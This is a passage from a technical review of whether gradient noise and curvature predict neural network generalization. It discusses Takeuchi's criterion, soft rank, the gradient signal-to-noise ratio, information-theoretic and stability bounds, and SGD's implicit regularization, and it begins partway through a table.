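| Original | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Inputs doubled | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Label noise variance of 4 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 0.04 |
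| 20 weights | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.02 |

Doubling the inputs and raising the label noise give the same gradient variance, but the generalization gaps differ by a factor of four. Gradient variance alone therefore predicts the gap only if the scale of the inputs stays fixed. The Hessian's trace also depends on the scale of the inputs, but not on the label noise. In a network, each layer's inputs are the outputs of the layer before, so their scale can differ between networks for reasons that don't affect generalization.

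### Why the formula is hard to apply to networks

The approximation gets worse as the number of weights approaches the number of examples. For a regression with Gaussian inputs, one can calculate the expected gap exactly and compare it with the formula. All cases below have 1,000 examples and a label noise variance of 1.

| Weights | Gap from the formula | Exact expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
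| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 900 | 0.90 | 5.0 |

Inverting the Hessian is another problem, because most of a network's Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero. Suppose a model has noise of 10, 1 and 0.001 along directions with curvatures of 10, 1 and 0.00001. The ratios of noise to curvature are 1, 1 and 100, so the direction with almost no noise or curvature dominates the result, and a tiny error in measuring its noise or curvature would change the result greatly.

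*On the interplay between noise and curvature* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by ignoring every eigenvalue below a thousandth of the largest, which would give 2 instead of 102 in this example. A lower cut-off sometimes made the estimates very noisy, and a higher one led to severe underestimates. Damping instead adds a small constant to every eigenvalue before inverting. A constant of 0.01 would give 2.1 here. The result depends on the choice of cut-off or constant, so values from different papers are hard to compare.

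The derivation also assumes a single, isolated minimum that moves slightly when the training set changes, but networks have many equivalent minima. Swapping two hidden units gives a different set of weights with the same loss. The ReLU unit $f(x)=w_2\max(0,w_1x)$ has a curve of equivalent weights, and the loss has no curvature along it at a minimum with zero residuals, so counting both weights would overstate the expected gap. The training procedure determines which minimum the network reaches, and Takeuchi's formula doesn't account for this.

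### Estimates on small networks

Thomas and colleagues tested the criterion on models small enough that they could compute the matrices exactly. They shrank images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN to 7×7 greyscale and trained five kinds of model: logistic regression, two fully connected networks and two small convolutional networks. They also varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training examples (5,000 to 50,000), giving 450 combinations. They trained each model for 750,000 steps, taking measurements every 75,000.

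In Thomas and colleagues' plots, the criterion closely followed the gap in loss across models, datasets and settings. The Hessian's trace was much more weakly related to the gap. In a separate test on 2,000 SVHN images, they varied the width of a network with one hidden layer and the share of randomly assigned labels. The criterion matched the gap more closely than either the number of weights divided by $N$ or a measure of how sensitive the loss is to changes in the input.

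They computed both matrices on test data. The formula uses averages over the true data distribution, so test data are the right choice in principle, but the result is then not a prediction from the training set. The test images also show directly which predictions are wrong.

The Fisher matrix $F$ could replace the Hessian with almost no loss of accuracy. After the start of training, the noise and Fisher matrices were nearly proportional, which suggested a much cheaper approximation:

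$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{\operatorname{tr}F}$$

If $\Sigma=\alpha F$, this ratio equals $\alpha$, while the full trace $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma F^{-1})$ equals $\alpha$ times the number of directions in which $F$ is nonzero. The ratio therefore leaves out the effective number of weights. The plots of Thomas and colleagues show a different offset for each dataset.

### Larger networks

Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, tested the easily computed ratio on more than 5,000 models, including a VGG-16 with about 134 million weights. An exact calculation would need about 200 terabytes of memory even for a ResNet-8. They used 15 combinations of network and dataset, and varied the learning rate, its decay, the momentum and sometimes the weight decay in each. They estimated the matrices on validation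 data and left out batch normalization and data augmentation.

The table gives Kendall's τ between the ratio that takes little compute and the gap in loss for some of the combinations. TinyMNIST is a version of MNIST with smaller images.

| Network | Data | Weights per training example | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | TinyMNIST | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Three layers | TinyMNIST | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Six layers | MNIST | 2.5 | 0.71 |
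| Simple convolutional | MNIST | 269 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.77 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-100 | 123 | 0.86 |

τ was between 0.47 and 0.88 in the ten combinations with more weights than examples, and between −0.44 and 0.80 in the other five. In the larger experiments, the trace of the noise matrix and the trace of the curvature matrix did not correlate with the gap when taken separately. This is direct evidence that the combination carries information that each part lacks, although it covers only comparisons within one architecture and dataset.

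The approximation sometimes changes the result. For the two-layer network on TinyMNIST, the full formula had a τ of 0.38, but the approximate ratio had a τ of −0.31. For the three-layer network, both were about −0.43, so the criterion itself failed.

Surprisingly, the ratio did best with more weights than examples, although the classical derivation assumes fewer weights than examples. Naganuma and colleagues explain this with the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a very wide network's weights hardly move during training and the network behaves like a linear model. They argue that this gives the loss a single minimum and a Fisher matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive.

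That argument has a gap, because a linear model with more weights than training examples fits the data at infinitely many points, even though gradient descent reaches only one of them from a given start. The Fisher matrix on the training data also has zero eigenvalues when the weights outnumber the examples times the outputs. When computed on validation images, the ratio may simply detect which networks make confident mistakes on new data.

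The criterion has predicted less well elsewhere. Naganuma and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark by Nakai and colleagues that covered over 40 measures and 10,000 hyperparameter settings. Measures based on information criteria in that benchmark often had negligible predictive power on ordinary test data, but could become highly predictive when the test data came from a different distribution. Benchmarks also have to use rough approximations. For example, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* uses only the diagonals of the two matrices, because inverting the full matrix is infeasible at that scale.

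### Why training data give the wrong ratio

Shoham and colleagues showed that the cheap ratio compares a classifier's errors with its stated uncertainty. If the errors are unrelated to the output gradients, it is roughly

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{\operatorname{tr}F}\approx\frac{\text{mean squared error of the predicted probabilities}}{\text{mean uncertainty}}$$

where the uncertainty of a prediction is 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. A calibrated classifier, which is right 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 90%, has a ratio of 1. An overconfident one has a ratio above 1.

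Suppose two binary classifiers each get every training image right and 10% of test images wrong. One always gives its chosen class a probability of 99%, and the other always gives 90%.

| Confidence | Ratio on training data | Ratio on test data | Gap in loss | Gap in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.46 | 10 points |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 10 points |

The ratio on test data ranks the two gaps in loss correctly, but the ratio on training data reverses their order. Neither ratio can explain the gap in error, which is the same in both cases. This limits how much Takeuchi's criterion can help answer the 2019 question, because Jiang and colleagues wanted to predict the gap in error.

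Shoham and colleagues prove a general version of the training-data problem. If a network gives every right label in its training data a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, the ratio is at most $2\varepsilon$, however badly the network does on new data. The measure of Jang and colleagues is the mean squared length of the example gradients, measured with the inverse Fisher matrix. This is Takeuchi's trace with $F$ in place of $H$, so it has the same weakness on training data. For the 100 examples with a mean loss of 0.01, dividing the measure by $N$ gives an expected gap of only 0.01 to 0.017. But a classifier that gets 10% of test images wrong has a test loss of at least 0.069, because it gives the right label a probability of at most one half on each of those images.

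### Soft rank

Shoham and colleagues conclude that only the part of the formula that counts effective weights can be estimated from training data. They measure it with the soft rank of the Hessian,

$$\operatorname{rank}_{\rho}(H)=\operatorname{tr}\!\left(H(H+\rho I)^{-1}\right)=\sum_i\frac{h_i}{h_i+\rho}$$

where $h_i$ are the eigenvalues and $\rho$ is the weight decay coefficient. An eigenvalue much larger than $\rho$ adds about 1 to the sum, and one much smaller adds almost nothing. With $\rho=0.01$, eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.001 add 0.999, 0.990 and 0.091, for a soft rank of 2.08.

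*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes a similar quantity, effective dimensionality, as the number of parameters that the data determine. By this measure, a solution is flatter if the data determine fewer directions, whether the curvature along those directions is 1 or 100.

Soft rank is much less sensitive to scale than the trace. With a weight decay of 0.01, doubling the inputs in the regression example raises the Hessian's trace from 10 to 40 but the soft rank only from 9.90 to 9.98. As the weight decay approaches zero, the soft rank approaches the ordinary rank, which doesn't change when one rescales the layers of a ReLU network.

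The link to the generalization gap requires two conditions:

- **Calibration:** the network's probabilities match the actual frequencies on new data.
- **No correlation with the derivatives:** the network's errors and confidence are unrelated to the first and second derivatives of its outputs. The part about first derivatives resembles the decoupling approximation for squared loss.

Under these conditions $\Sigma$, $F$ and $H$ are equal, apart from the contribution of weight decay. For large $N$ the expected gap is then at most the soft rank divided by $N$, and close to it if the weight decay is small. When the model is not calibrated, Shoham and colleagues multiply the soft rank by the easily computed ratio, which restores the factor that Thomas and colleagues left out. They find that the ratio alone severely underestimates the gap.

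Calibration is a strong assumption for a network that fits all its training data. The 99% classifier in the table above has a test ratio of 9.9, so its soft rank would understate the gap in loss about tenfold even if the other assumptions held.

They tested soft rank on the same three datasets as Thomas and colleagues, again with 7×7 images, using three small networks and 5,000 to 20,000 training examples. They varied the weight decay, batch size and learning rate, and trained with Adam for 200,000 steps. The table shows τ between the gap and measures computed from training data alone, using the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian.

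| Measure | τ |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Log-determinant, $\tfrac12\log\det(F/\rho+I)$ | 0.82 |
| Soft rank, layer-by-layer approximation | 0.78 |
| Soft rank, diagonal approximation | 0.68 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

The log-determinant comes from Bayesian model selection. Like soft rank, it grows more and more slowly as an eigenvalue increases. Both measures predict generalization far better than the trace or the largest eigenvalue.

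But the comparison favours measures that contain the weight decay coefficient $\rho$. The experiment used seven values of $\rho$, from $0.01/N$ to $100{,}000/N$, so the largest was between 5 and 20. Such strong decay probably pushes the weights almost to zero, which makes both the gap and the soft rank small. Every measure with a τ above 0.6 contains $\rho$, while the trace and the largest eigenvalue do not. Part of the advantage of the measures with $\rho$ could therefore come from $\rho$ itself. A comparison with $1/\rho$ alone, or among networks with the same weight decay, would show how much the curvature adds. The table also leaves out gradient variance, so it doesn't show whether soft rank would beat the 2019 measure.

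Shoham and colleagues also calculated τ within moving windows that covered half of the networks. The correlation weakened as overfitting increased, especially for soft rank, and strengthened as calibration improved. The 2019 networks reached a training loss of 0.01, so they are in the range where soft rank is least reliable.

### The gradient signal-to-noise ratio

A different approach compares the noise with the average gradient instead of the curvature. In *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, Liu and colleagues define the gradient signal-to-noise ratio of weight $j$ as

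$$r_j=\frac{\bar g_j^{\,2}}{\Sigma_{jj}}$$

where $\bar g_j$ is the mean and $\Sigma_{jj}$ the variance of that weight's gradient over the data distribution. A high ratio means that most examples push the weight in the same direction.

Their argument follows one small step of gradient descent on the whole training set. The training gradient is the true mean gradient $\bar g$ plus a random error with total variance $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/N$. The step lowers the training loss by the learning rate times the squared length of the training gradient, error included. The test loss benefits only from the part that the test data share, which is $\bar g$. The ratio of the two expected decreases is

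$$R=\frac{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2}{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/N}$$

and the gap grows by $\eta\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/N$ on average. (Some theorems bound the gap by adding up noise terms like this over the whole of training.)

With 1,000 examples, a gradient variance of 10 and a squared mean gradient of 0.09, $R$ is 0.9, so the test loss falls 90% as much as the training loss. Once the squared mean gradient shrinks to 0.01, $R$ is 0.5.

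$R$ also gives a way to combine the ratios of all the weights into one number. It equals

$$R=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_j W_j\,\frac{1}{r_j+1/N}$$

where $W_j$ is the share of the expected fall in training loss that comes from updating weight $j$. Rescaling a weight leaves $r_j$ unchanged but changes $W_j$, so the combined number still depends on how one writes the network.

The derivation assumes that the training and test gradients have the same distribution. This holds at the start of training, when the weights don't yet depend on the training set, but fails as the network fits the data. The formula also describes how fast the gap grows at each step, so one would have to follow the ratio throughout training rather than simply replace the final gradient variance with the ratio's final value.

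To test the formula, Liu and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST with full-batch gradient descent. They varied the training set from 1,000 to 15,000 images, the share of randomly changed labels from 0 to 50%, and the number of channels from 6 to 20. For each setting, they trained on ten separate training sets and compared the measured value of $R$ with the value calculated from the gradient statistics. The two values agreed well early in training and less closely later, but they were still highly correlated at epoch 2,500. On CIFAR-10, where the networks used batch normalization, the match was not exact even at the start.

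These experiments support the formula for a single step. They don't test whether networks with higher ratios end up with smaller generalization gaps when the learning rate, batch size or optimizer varies. The 2019 study ran that kind of test for gradient variance.

In another experiment, the average ratio rose early in training and stayed high with real labels, but stayed low throughout with random labels, even though the networks fitted both. In a small two-layer network, the second layer's ratio rose only if the first layer was also trained. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the rise comes from learning useful features. A measure that separates real from random labels may still fail to rank networks that all learned from real labels.

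Later work has mostly used the ratio as a practical guide. *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters* (2023) applies it to image classifiers that must handle kinds of images absent from training, and notes that Liu and colleagues offered no clear way to raise it. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) lists further uses in network compression and architecture search, but calls this line of research relatively underexplored.

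## Do any theorems link gradient noise to generalization?

Two kinds of theorem are relevant, but neither justifies measuring gradient noise only at the end of training. Information-theoretic theorems bound the generalization gap using the gradient variance summed over all of training and the curvature of the final solution. Stability theorems show that gradient descent with a large learning rate cannot overfit in small networks with one input, but the guarantee is very weak for networks with many inputs. These theorems give upper bounds on the gap, whereas Takeuchi's criterion estimates it. All of these results concern the gap in loss, not in error.

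### Information about the training sample

Suppose an algorithm returns the same weights whatever the training sample is. On average, those weights fit the training examples no better than new ones, so the expected gap is zero. A gap arises only if the weights depend on the particular examples in the sample. Mutual information measures how strongly they depend on them. For final weights $W$ and a training sample $S$, it is

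$$I(W;S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(W\mid S)}{p(W)}\right]$$

where $p(W\mid S)$ is the probability density of the final weights given the sample and $p(W)$ is their density averaged over all possible samples. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If the weights are independent of the sample, the two densities are equal and the information is zero. An algorithm that chooses among 1,024 fixed settings of the weights can reveal at most $\ln 1024$, or 6.9 nats.

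Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, start from a known inequality for a training sample of $N$ independent examples:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{test loss}-\text{training loss}]\,\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2R^2\,I(W;S)}{N}}$$

The constant $R$ limits how widely the loss varies from one random example to the next (the loss must be $R$-subgaussian for any weights). If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, $R$ can be ½. With 50,000 examples, the expected gap is then at most 0.01 if the weights contain 10 nats of information about the training data, and at most 0.1 if they contain 1,000. At 100,000 nats the limit is 1, which the gap can't exceed anyway.

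For SGD the information can be infinite. The weights are real numbers, so their exact values may be enough to identify the training sample.

### Adding imaginary noise

Neu and colleagues get around this by adding noise to the weights only in the analysis. Next to the real path of the weights $W_t$ they define a second path,

$$\widetilde W_{t+1} = \widetilde W_t - \eta_t\,\hat g_t + \varepsilon_t$$

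where $\hat g_t$ is the minibatch gradient at the real weights and $\varepsilon_t$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$ in each weight. Training itself doesn't change, and the second path ends at the real final weights plus the accumulated noise. The gap of the real network is then the gap of the noisy one plus a correction for how the noise changes the training loss and the test loss.

The first part depends on how much the noisy weights reveal. They can't reveal more than the whole noisy path does, and the information in the path is a sum over the steps. At each step, the noise partly hides which gradient the algorithm used. If the minibatch gradient has variance $V$, the step reveals at most about $\eta^2V/2\sigma^2$ nats. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a variance of 1, the limit is 50 nats for $\sigma = 0.01$ and 0.5 nats for $\sigma = 0.1$.

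More noise hides more information but makes the correction larger. Near a minimum, noise with a total variance of $s^2$ per weight raises the training loss by about $\tfrac12 s^2\operatorname{tr}H$, so a flat solution allows more noise for the same increase in loss.

Neu and colleagues' bound contains a third quantity, the sensitivity of the gradient to noise along the path. *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD* (Wang and Mao, 2021) removes it, leaving only the gradient variance and the curvature.

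### One theorem in full

The theorem by Wang and Mao assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the loss is $R$-subgaussian and twice differentiable. It also assumes that the imaginary noise has variances that don't depend on the loss, and that adding it to the final weights does not lower the average loss on new data. After $T$ steps of SGD,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test loss}-\text{training loss}] \le \frac32\left(\frac{R^2\,T}{N}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t^2\,\mathbb{E}[V_t]\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{tr}H(W_T)]\right)^{1/3}$$

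- $\eta_t^2\,\mathbb{E}[V_t]$ is the squared learning rate times the gradient variance at step $t$. The sum is a limit on how much the path reveals, apart from constants and the noise level.
- $\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{tr}H(W_T)]$ is the expected trace of the Hessian at the final weights, which determines the cost of the imaginary noise.
- $R^2/N$ comes from the basic inequality, so more training examples lower the limit.
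- The factor $T$ is there because the noise accumulates over $T$ steps.

The cube root comes from choosing the noise level $\sigma$ that minimizes the bound. If $\sigma$ is the same at every step and $h$ is the trace, the bound has the form $a/\sigma + \tfrac12T\sigma^2h$, where $a^2$ is $R^2/N$ times the sum. It is smallest when $\sigma^3 = a/(Th)$, where it equals $\tfrac32(a^2Th)^{1/3}$.

$V_t$ measures the squared distance between the minibatch gradient and the gradient averaged over new data and over training runs, whereas the gradient variance in the earlier sections uses the distance from the full gradient on the training set. Once the network has fitted its examples, the gradient on new data can be much larger than the gradient on the training data. Neu and colleagues use a similar definition and warn that it is hard to interpret when training passes over the data more than once.

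The theorem's bound can easily be too large to be useful. With a loss between 0 and 1, 50,000 examples, 10,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.01, a constant $V_t$ of 0.1 and a trace of 100, the bound on the gap is 1.2, although the gap cannot exceed 1. Reducing the variance a thousandfold would reduce the bound only tenfold, to 0.12.

### The bound depends on the whole path

Suppose two networks each train for 10,000 steps at the same learning rate. For the first 1,000 steps, the gradient variance is 1 for the first network and 0.1 for the second. Both then have a variance of 0.01 until the end, and both solutions have the same curvature. The variances add up to 1,090 for the first network and 190 for the second, so the bound on the generalization gap is about 1.8 times as high for the first. The final gradient variance is the same for both, and it is only one of the 10,000 terms in the sum,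 so a low value at the end doesn't make the bound small.

Wang and Mao also observed that gradient variance can be low at the end of training in a network that has overfitted. They trained a small network on MNIST and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with some labels replaced by random ones. The variance first fell while training and test accuracy rose together. It then rose as the network began to memorize the wrong labels and the two accuracies diverged. By the time it fell again, the gap between training and test accuracy had reached its maximum.

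The theorem has no simple implication for the learning rate, although the squared learning rate in the sum seems to favour small steps. In experiments by Wang and Mao, a higher learning rate increased the sum but lowered the curvature. The earlier stability limits suggest a similar trade-off. Under squared loss, the variance per minibatch near a stable minimum is at most about $4L/\eta$ and the trace of the Hessian is at most $2/\eta$. The product of the squared learning rate, the variance and the trace is therefore at most about $8L$, whatever the learning rate.

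Batch size is a bigger problem for the bound. Halving the batch size at a fixed number of epochs doubles the number of steps and roughly doubles the variance of each minibatch gradient. The expression inside the cube root then grows eightfold, so the bound doubles unless the curvature falls. But in practice, smaller batches often give smaller generalization gaps. Neu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound improves with larger batches, contrary to common experience, and that their analysis doesn't explain why SGD would find paths with little gradient variance.

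Wang and Mao compared their bound with measured generalization gaps as they varied network width and the share of random labels. The bound followed the trend of the gap in every case, and it fell as the networks got wider, unlike many classical bounds. They did not vary the learning rate or batch size in that comparison.

### Tightening the bound with flatness

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, tested Wang and Mao's bound on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the batch size decreased, the measured generalization gap shrank but the bound grew. The curvature part of the bound followed the gap to some extent, while the gradient variance part moved in the opposite direction. Peng and colleagues suspect that gradient variance is too indirect a measure of flatness, because it approximates the Hessian's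 trace only under extra conditions, such as a loss close to zero.

The imaginary noise is equally strong in every direction and the same for every training run, so their improvement adds a second imaginary change, a shift of the weights that can depend on everything that happened in the run, including the training data. They call the resulting path the "omniscient trajectory". The shift moves the final weights of different runs closer together, so it is harder to tell from the weights which sample produced them.

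Shifting the final weights to their average over runs changes the loss little in flat directions. Suppose the weights typically differ from this average by 1 along two directions, one with a curvature of 0.01 and one with a curvature of 100. The shift changes the loss by about 0.005 in the first direction and 50 in the second. The bound is therefore small if the solutions are flat and the runs differ mainly along the flat directions.

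The test of the bound used six ResNet-18 networks at each setting, each trained on a different sixth of the CIFAR-10 training images with a capped cross-entropy loss. The settings varied in learning rate, batch size, width, depth, weight decay, label noise and amount of data. The new bound followed the generalization gap as these settings changed and was only a few percent above it. The information term was about 1 in Wang and Mao's bound, 0.01 in a version of a bound by Neu and colleagues, and 10⁻⁸ in the new one.

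The close match is little evidence about gradient noise, because almost all of the new bound comes from the term for the shift, which Peng and colleagues compute with images outside the training set. Their main results put a very large weight on hiding information. By their formula, the shift then moves each network almost exactly to the average of the final weights over many runs. That average doesn't depend on any one training sample, so its expected gap is zero. The shift therefore removes nearly the whole gap of the original network, and the bound amounts to measuring that gap on held-out data. Peng and colleagues say the major limitation of their bound is that it relies on gradients from new data.

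The older bounds became looser when given the same held-out images, on which the Hessian's trace was orders of magnitude larger than on the training images. The part of the new bound that measures information still moved in the wrong direction when the learning rate changed, but it was too small to affect the total.

For some convex losses, earlier information-theoretic bounds stay above a fixed value no matter how large the number of examples $N$ is, even though gradient descent generalizes well. With the shift, the bound falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$.

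### Stable minima with one input

The second kind of theorem starts from the stability condition, which requires the Hessian's largest eigenvalue to be at most $2/\eta$. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, study networks with one input, one hidden layer of ReLU units and one output, trained with squared loss and full-batch gradient descent. Such a network computes a function $f(x)$ made of straight segments. Fitting noisy data exactly takes many sharp bends, and the theorem limits how much a stable solution can bend:

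$$\int |f''(x)|\,q(x)\,dx \;\le\; \frac1\eta - \frac12 + x_{\max}\sqrt{2L}$$

The integral adds up the changes in slope, each multiplied by a weight $q(x)$ that is large in the middle of the data and falls towards the ends. The inputs lie between $-x_{\max}$ and $x_{\max}$, with $x_{\max}$ at least 1, and $L$ is the training loss. The same limit holds for networks of any width.

For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the weight is about 0.14 at $x=0$ and 0.00017 at $x=0.9$. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a loss of 0.02, the right-hand side is 1.7, so the slope can change by at most about 12 in total at $x=0$ and almost 10,000 at $x=0.9$. Lowering the learning rate to 0.05 raises the limit at $x=0$ to about 140.

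Qiao and colleagues derive three main results from this limit:

- **Noise:** If the inputs are evenly spaced and the labels are pure noise, no stable solution fits all the labels once there is enough data. Gradient descent can converge to such a solution only if the learning rate is of order $1/N^2$ or smaller.
- **Generalization gap:** Away from the ends of the data, the gap of any stable solution with bounded outputs shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-2/5}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Ten times as much data lowers the limit by a factor of about 2.5.
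- **Accuracy:** The squared distance from the true function shrinks as $N^{-4/5}$, close to the best possible rate for functions of this kind. This requires bounded weights and a solution that fits the training data at least as well as the true function does.

They have no proof that gradient descent reaches a solution that meets the last condition, though it did in their experiments. A learning rate that is too high can also prevent gradient descent from reaching such a solution, because the stable solutions may then be too simple to fit the true function. In the experiments, the error first fell and then rose as the learning rate increased.

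These theorems are about curvature. With full-batch training there is no minibatch noise at all, and gradient variance doesn't appear in the results. But the proof contains an inequality that can bring it in. The largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ is at least 1 plus twice the weighted integral, and the trace of $G$ is at least as large as that eigenvalue. If losses and output gradients are unrelated, the trace is about $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/2L$ near a minimum, which gives

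$$\int |f''(x)|\,q(x)\,dx \;\lesssim\; \frac12\left(\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{2L}-1\right)$$

With a loss of 0.01 and a gradient variance of 0.1, the weighted bending is at most about 2. For these small networks, low gradient variance at a given loss therefore implies a smoother function, which is close to what the 2019 proposal requires. But the step from curvature to variance relies on the decoupling approximation and on squared loss, and the 2019 networks used cross-entropy.

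### More inputs weaken the guarantee

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, extend the analysis to networks with $d$ inputs. They assume the inputs are spread uniformly over a ball, and again use one hidden layer, squared loss and full-batch gradient descent. Stable solutions still generalize as the amount of data grows, but the rate depends on $d$. They prove that the gap is at most of order $N^{-1/(2d+2)}$, and that no guarantee covering all stable solutions can shrink faster than $N^{-2/(d+1)}$. For the small-weight solutions that weight decay favours, the gap shrinks about as fast as $N^{-1/4}$ for any number of inputs.

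The table shows how many times more data it takes to halve each of these quantities, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Inputs | Proven upper limit | Best possible guarantee from stability | Upper limit for small weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,096 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 4.2 million | 45 | 16 |
| 20 | 4.4 trillion | 1,400 | 16 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a guarantee of this kind would be worthless if images filled a ball evenly. Real images are more structured than that, which may make the guarantee much more useful.

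The guarantee weakens because a hidden unit that is active on very few examples hardly affects the average curvature, even if its weights are large. The factor that limits a unit's size is roughly $(1-|t|)^{d+2}$, where $d$ is the input dimension and $t$ is the distance from the centre of the ball at which the unit becomes active. For a unit that is active only beyond 90% of the radius, this factor is $10^{-3}$ with one input dimension and $10^{-12}$ with ten. A high-dimensional ball also has exponentially many separate regions near its surface, each of which can hold such a unit. The network can use these units to fit individual noisy labels while staying flat. Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering".

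They observed it in a network with 2,048 hidden units, trained on 512 noisy examples with ten inputs. The true function was linear and the noise had a variance of 1. With a learning rate of 0.9 and no weight decay, the largest eigenvalue hovered around the stability limit of 2.2, and each unit was active on at most about 10% of the examples. The mean squared error was about 1.1, roughly that of a network that fits all the noise. With weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01, the error was 0.055.

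A separate experiment varied the number of examples $N$ from 32 to 512 and the number of inputs from one to five. With five inputs and no weight decay, the error fell only as about $N^{-0.1}$, so halving it would take roughly 1,000 times as much data. With weight decay, it fell faster than $N^{-0.5}$, so four times as much data would be enough to halve it.

Gradient variance would probably miss this kind of overfitting too. Under squared loss, it is each example's loss times the squared length of its output gradient, averaged over examples, so a unit that is active on 1% of the examples contributes to only 1% of the terms. If the unit fits those examples almost exactly, their losses are close to zero and it contributes even less.

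Liang and colleagues leave deeper networks, adaptive optimizers and other input distributions to future work. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) studies the role of the data's geometry.

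## Does reducing gradient variance during training improve generalization?

Penalizing gradient noise during training often raises test accuracy, especially when the learning rate is too small or the batches are too large. But the penalties also change other aspects of training and work best when they start early. The results are therefore better evidence about gradient noise early in training than about low variance at the end.

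An experiment can rule out explanations that a correlation can't. If researchers add a penalty on gradient variance and keep the learning rate, batch size and other settings fixed, those settings can't explain a change in the generalization gap. The main weakness of such experiments is that the penalty can have other effects, such as stabilizing training or stopping the network from fitting the training data closely. Most of the studies also report test accuracy instead of the gap, and the two are interchangeable only if every network fits its training data almost perfectly.

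### The penalty that SGD already applies

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that SGD with a small learning rate follows, on average, the path of steepest descent on a modified loss that includes a penalty on the size of the minibatch gradients.

The derivation compares training with gradient flow, the smooth path that the weights would follow if the steps were infinitely small. Over a time $\eta$, gradient flow takes the weights from $w$ to

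$$w - \eta\nabla L + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}H\nabla L + \dots$$

The last term arises because the gradient changes along the way. Gradient descent lacks this term because it uses the gradient at the starting point for the whole step. Adding $\frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ to the loss would cancel the term, since the gradient of $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ is $2H\nabla L$, and gradient flow would then end at the same point as gradient descent. Barrett and Dherin derived this modified loss in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020).

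For SGD, suppose that an epoch has $m = N/B$ steps, one on each minibatch. Let $\hat g_j$ and $\hat H_j$ be the gradient and Hessian of minibatch $j$ at the weights where the epoch starts. By the time SGD reaches minibatch $j$, each earlier step $k$ has changed that minibatch's gradient by about $-\eta\hat H_j\hat g_k$. The weights at the end of the epoch are therefore

$$w_m \approx w_0 - m\eta\nabla L + \eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k\text{ before }j}\hat H_j\,\hat g_k$$

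The next step is to average over all orders of the same minibatches. Minibatch $k$ comes before $j$ in half of them, so the double sum is on average half the sum over all pairs of different minibatches:

$$\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq k}\hat H_j\,\hat g_k = \tfrac{m^2}{2}H\nabla L - \tfrac12\sum_j\hat H_j\,\hat g_j$$

Gradient flow on the training loss over a time $m\eta$ also produces the first part. The second part is new, and gradient flow produces it if the loss is

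$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\cdot\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert\hat g_j\rVert^2$$

Averaging over the ways of dividing the examples into minibatches splits the penalty into two parts:

$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 + \frac{\eta}{4B}\cdot\frac{N-B}{N-1}\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$$

The last term penalizes gradient variance in proportion to $\eta/B$, so a higher learning rate or a smaller batch pushes training harder towards weights where the examples' gradients are similar.

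The two pairs of examples from the section on stability can be used to check the formula for the modified loss. One pair has curvatures 1 and 1, the other has 2 and 0, and both have the training loss $\frac12w^2$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, an epoch of SGD takes the weight from 1 to 0.81 for the first pair and to 0.80 for the second. Gradient flow gives 0.819 for both pairs on the training loss, but 0.811 and 0.803 on the modified loss. The modified loss therefore accounts for most of the difference that the scattered gradients make.

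### What "on average" and "small" exclude

The theorem describes the weights averaged over many minibatch orderings. It leaves out how far individual runs spread around that average, so it does not capture any benefit from the random movement itself.

It also requires $m\eta$ to be small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. With 50,000 images and a batch size of 32, $m\eta$ is about 3 at a learning rate of 0.002 and about 156 at 0.1. The expansion breaks down near the stability limit, so the formula can't describe the oscillations that keep curvature near $2/\eta$.

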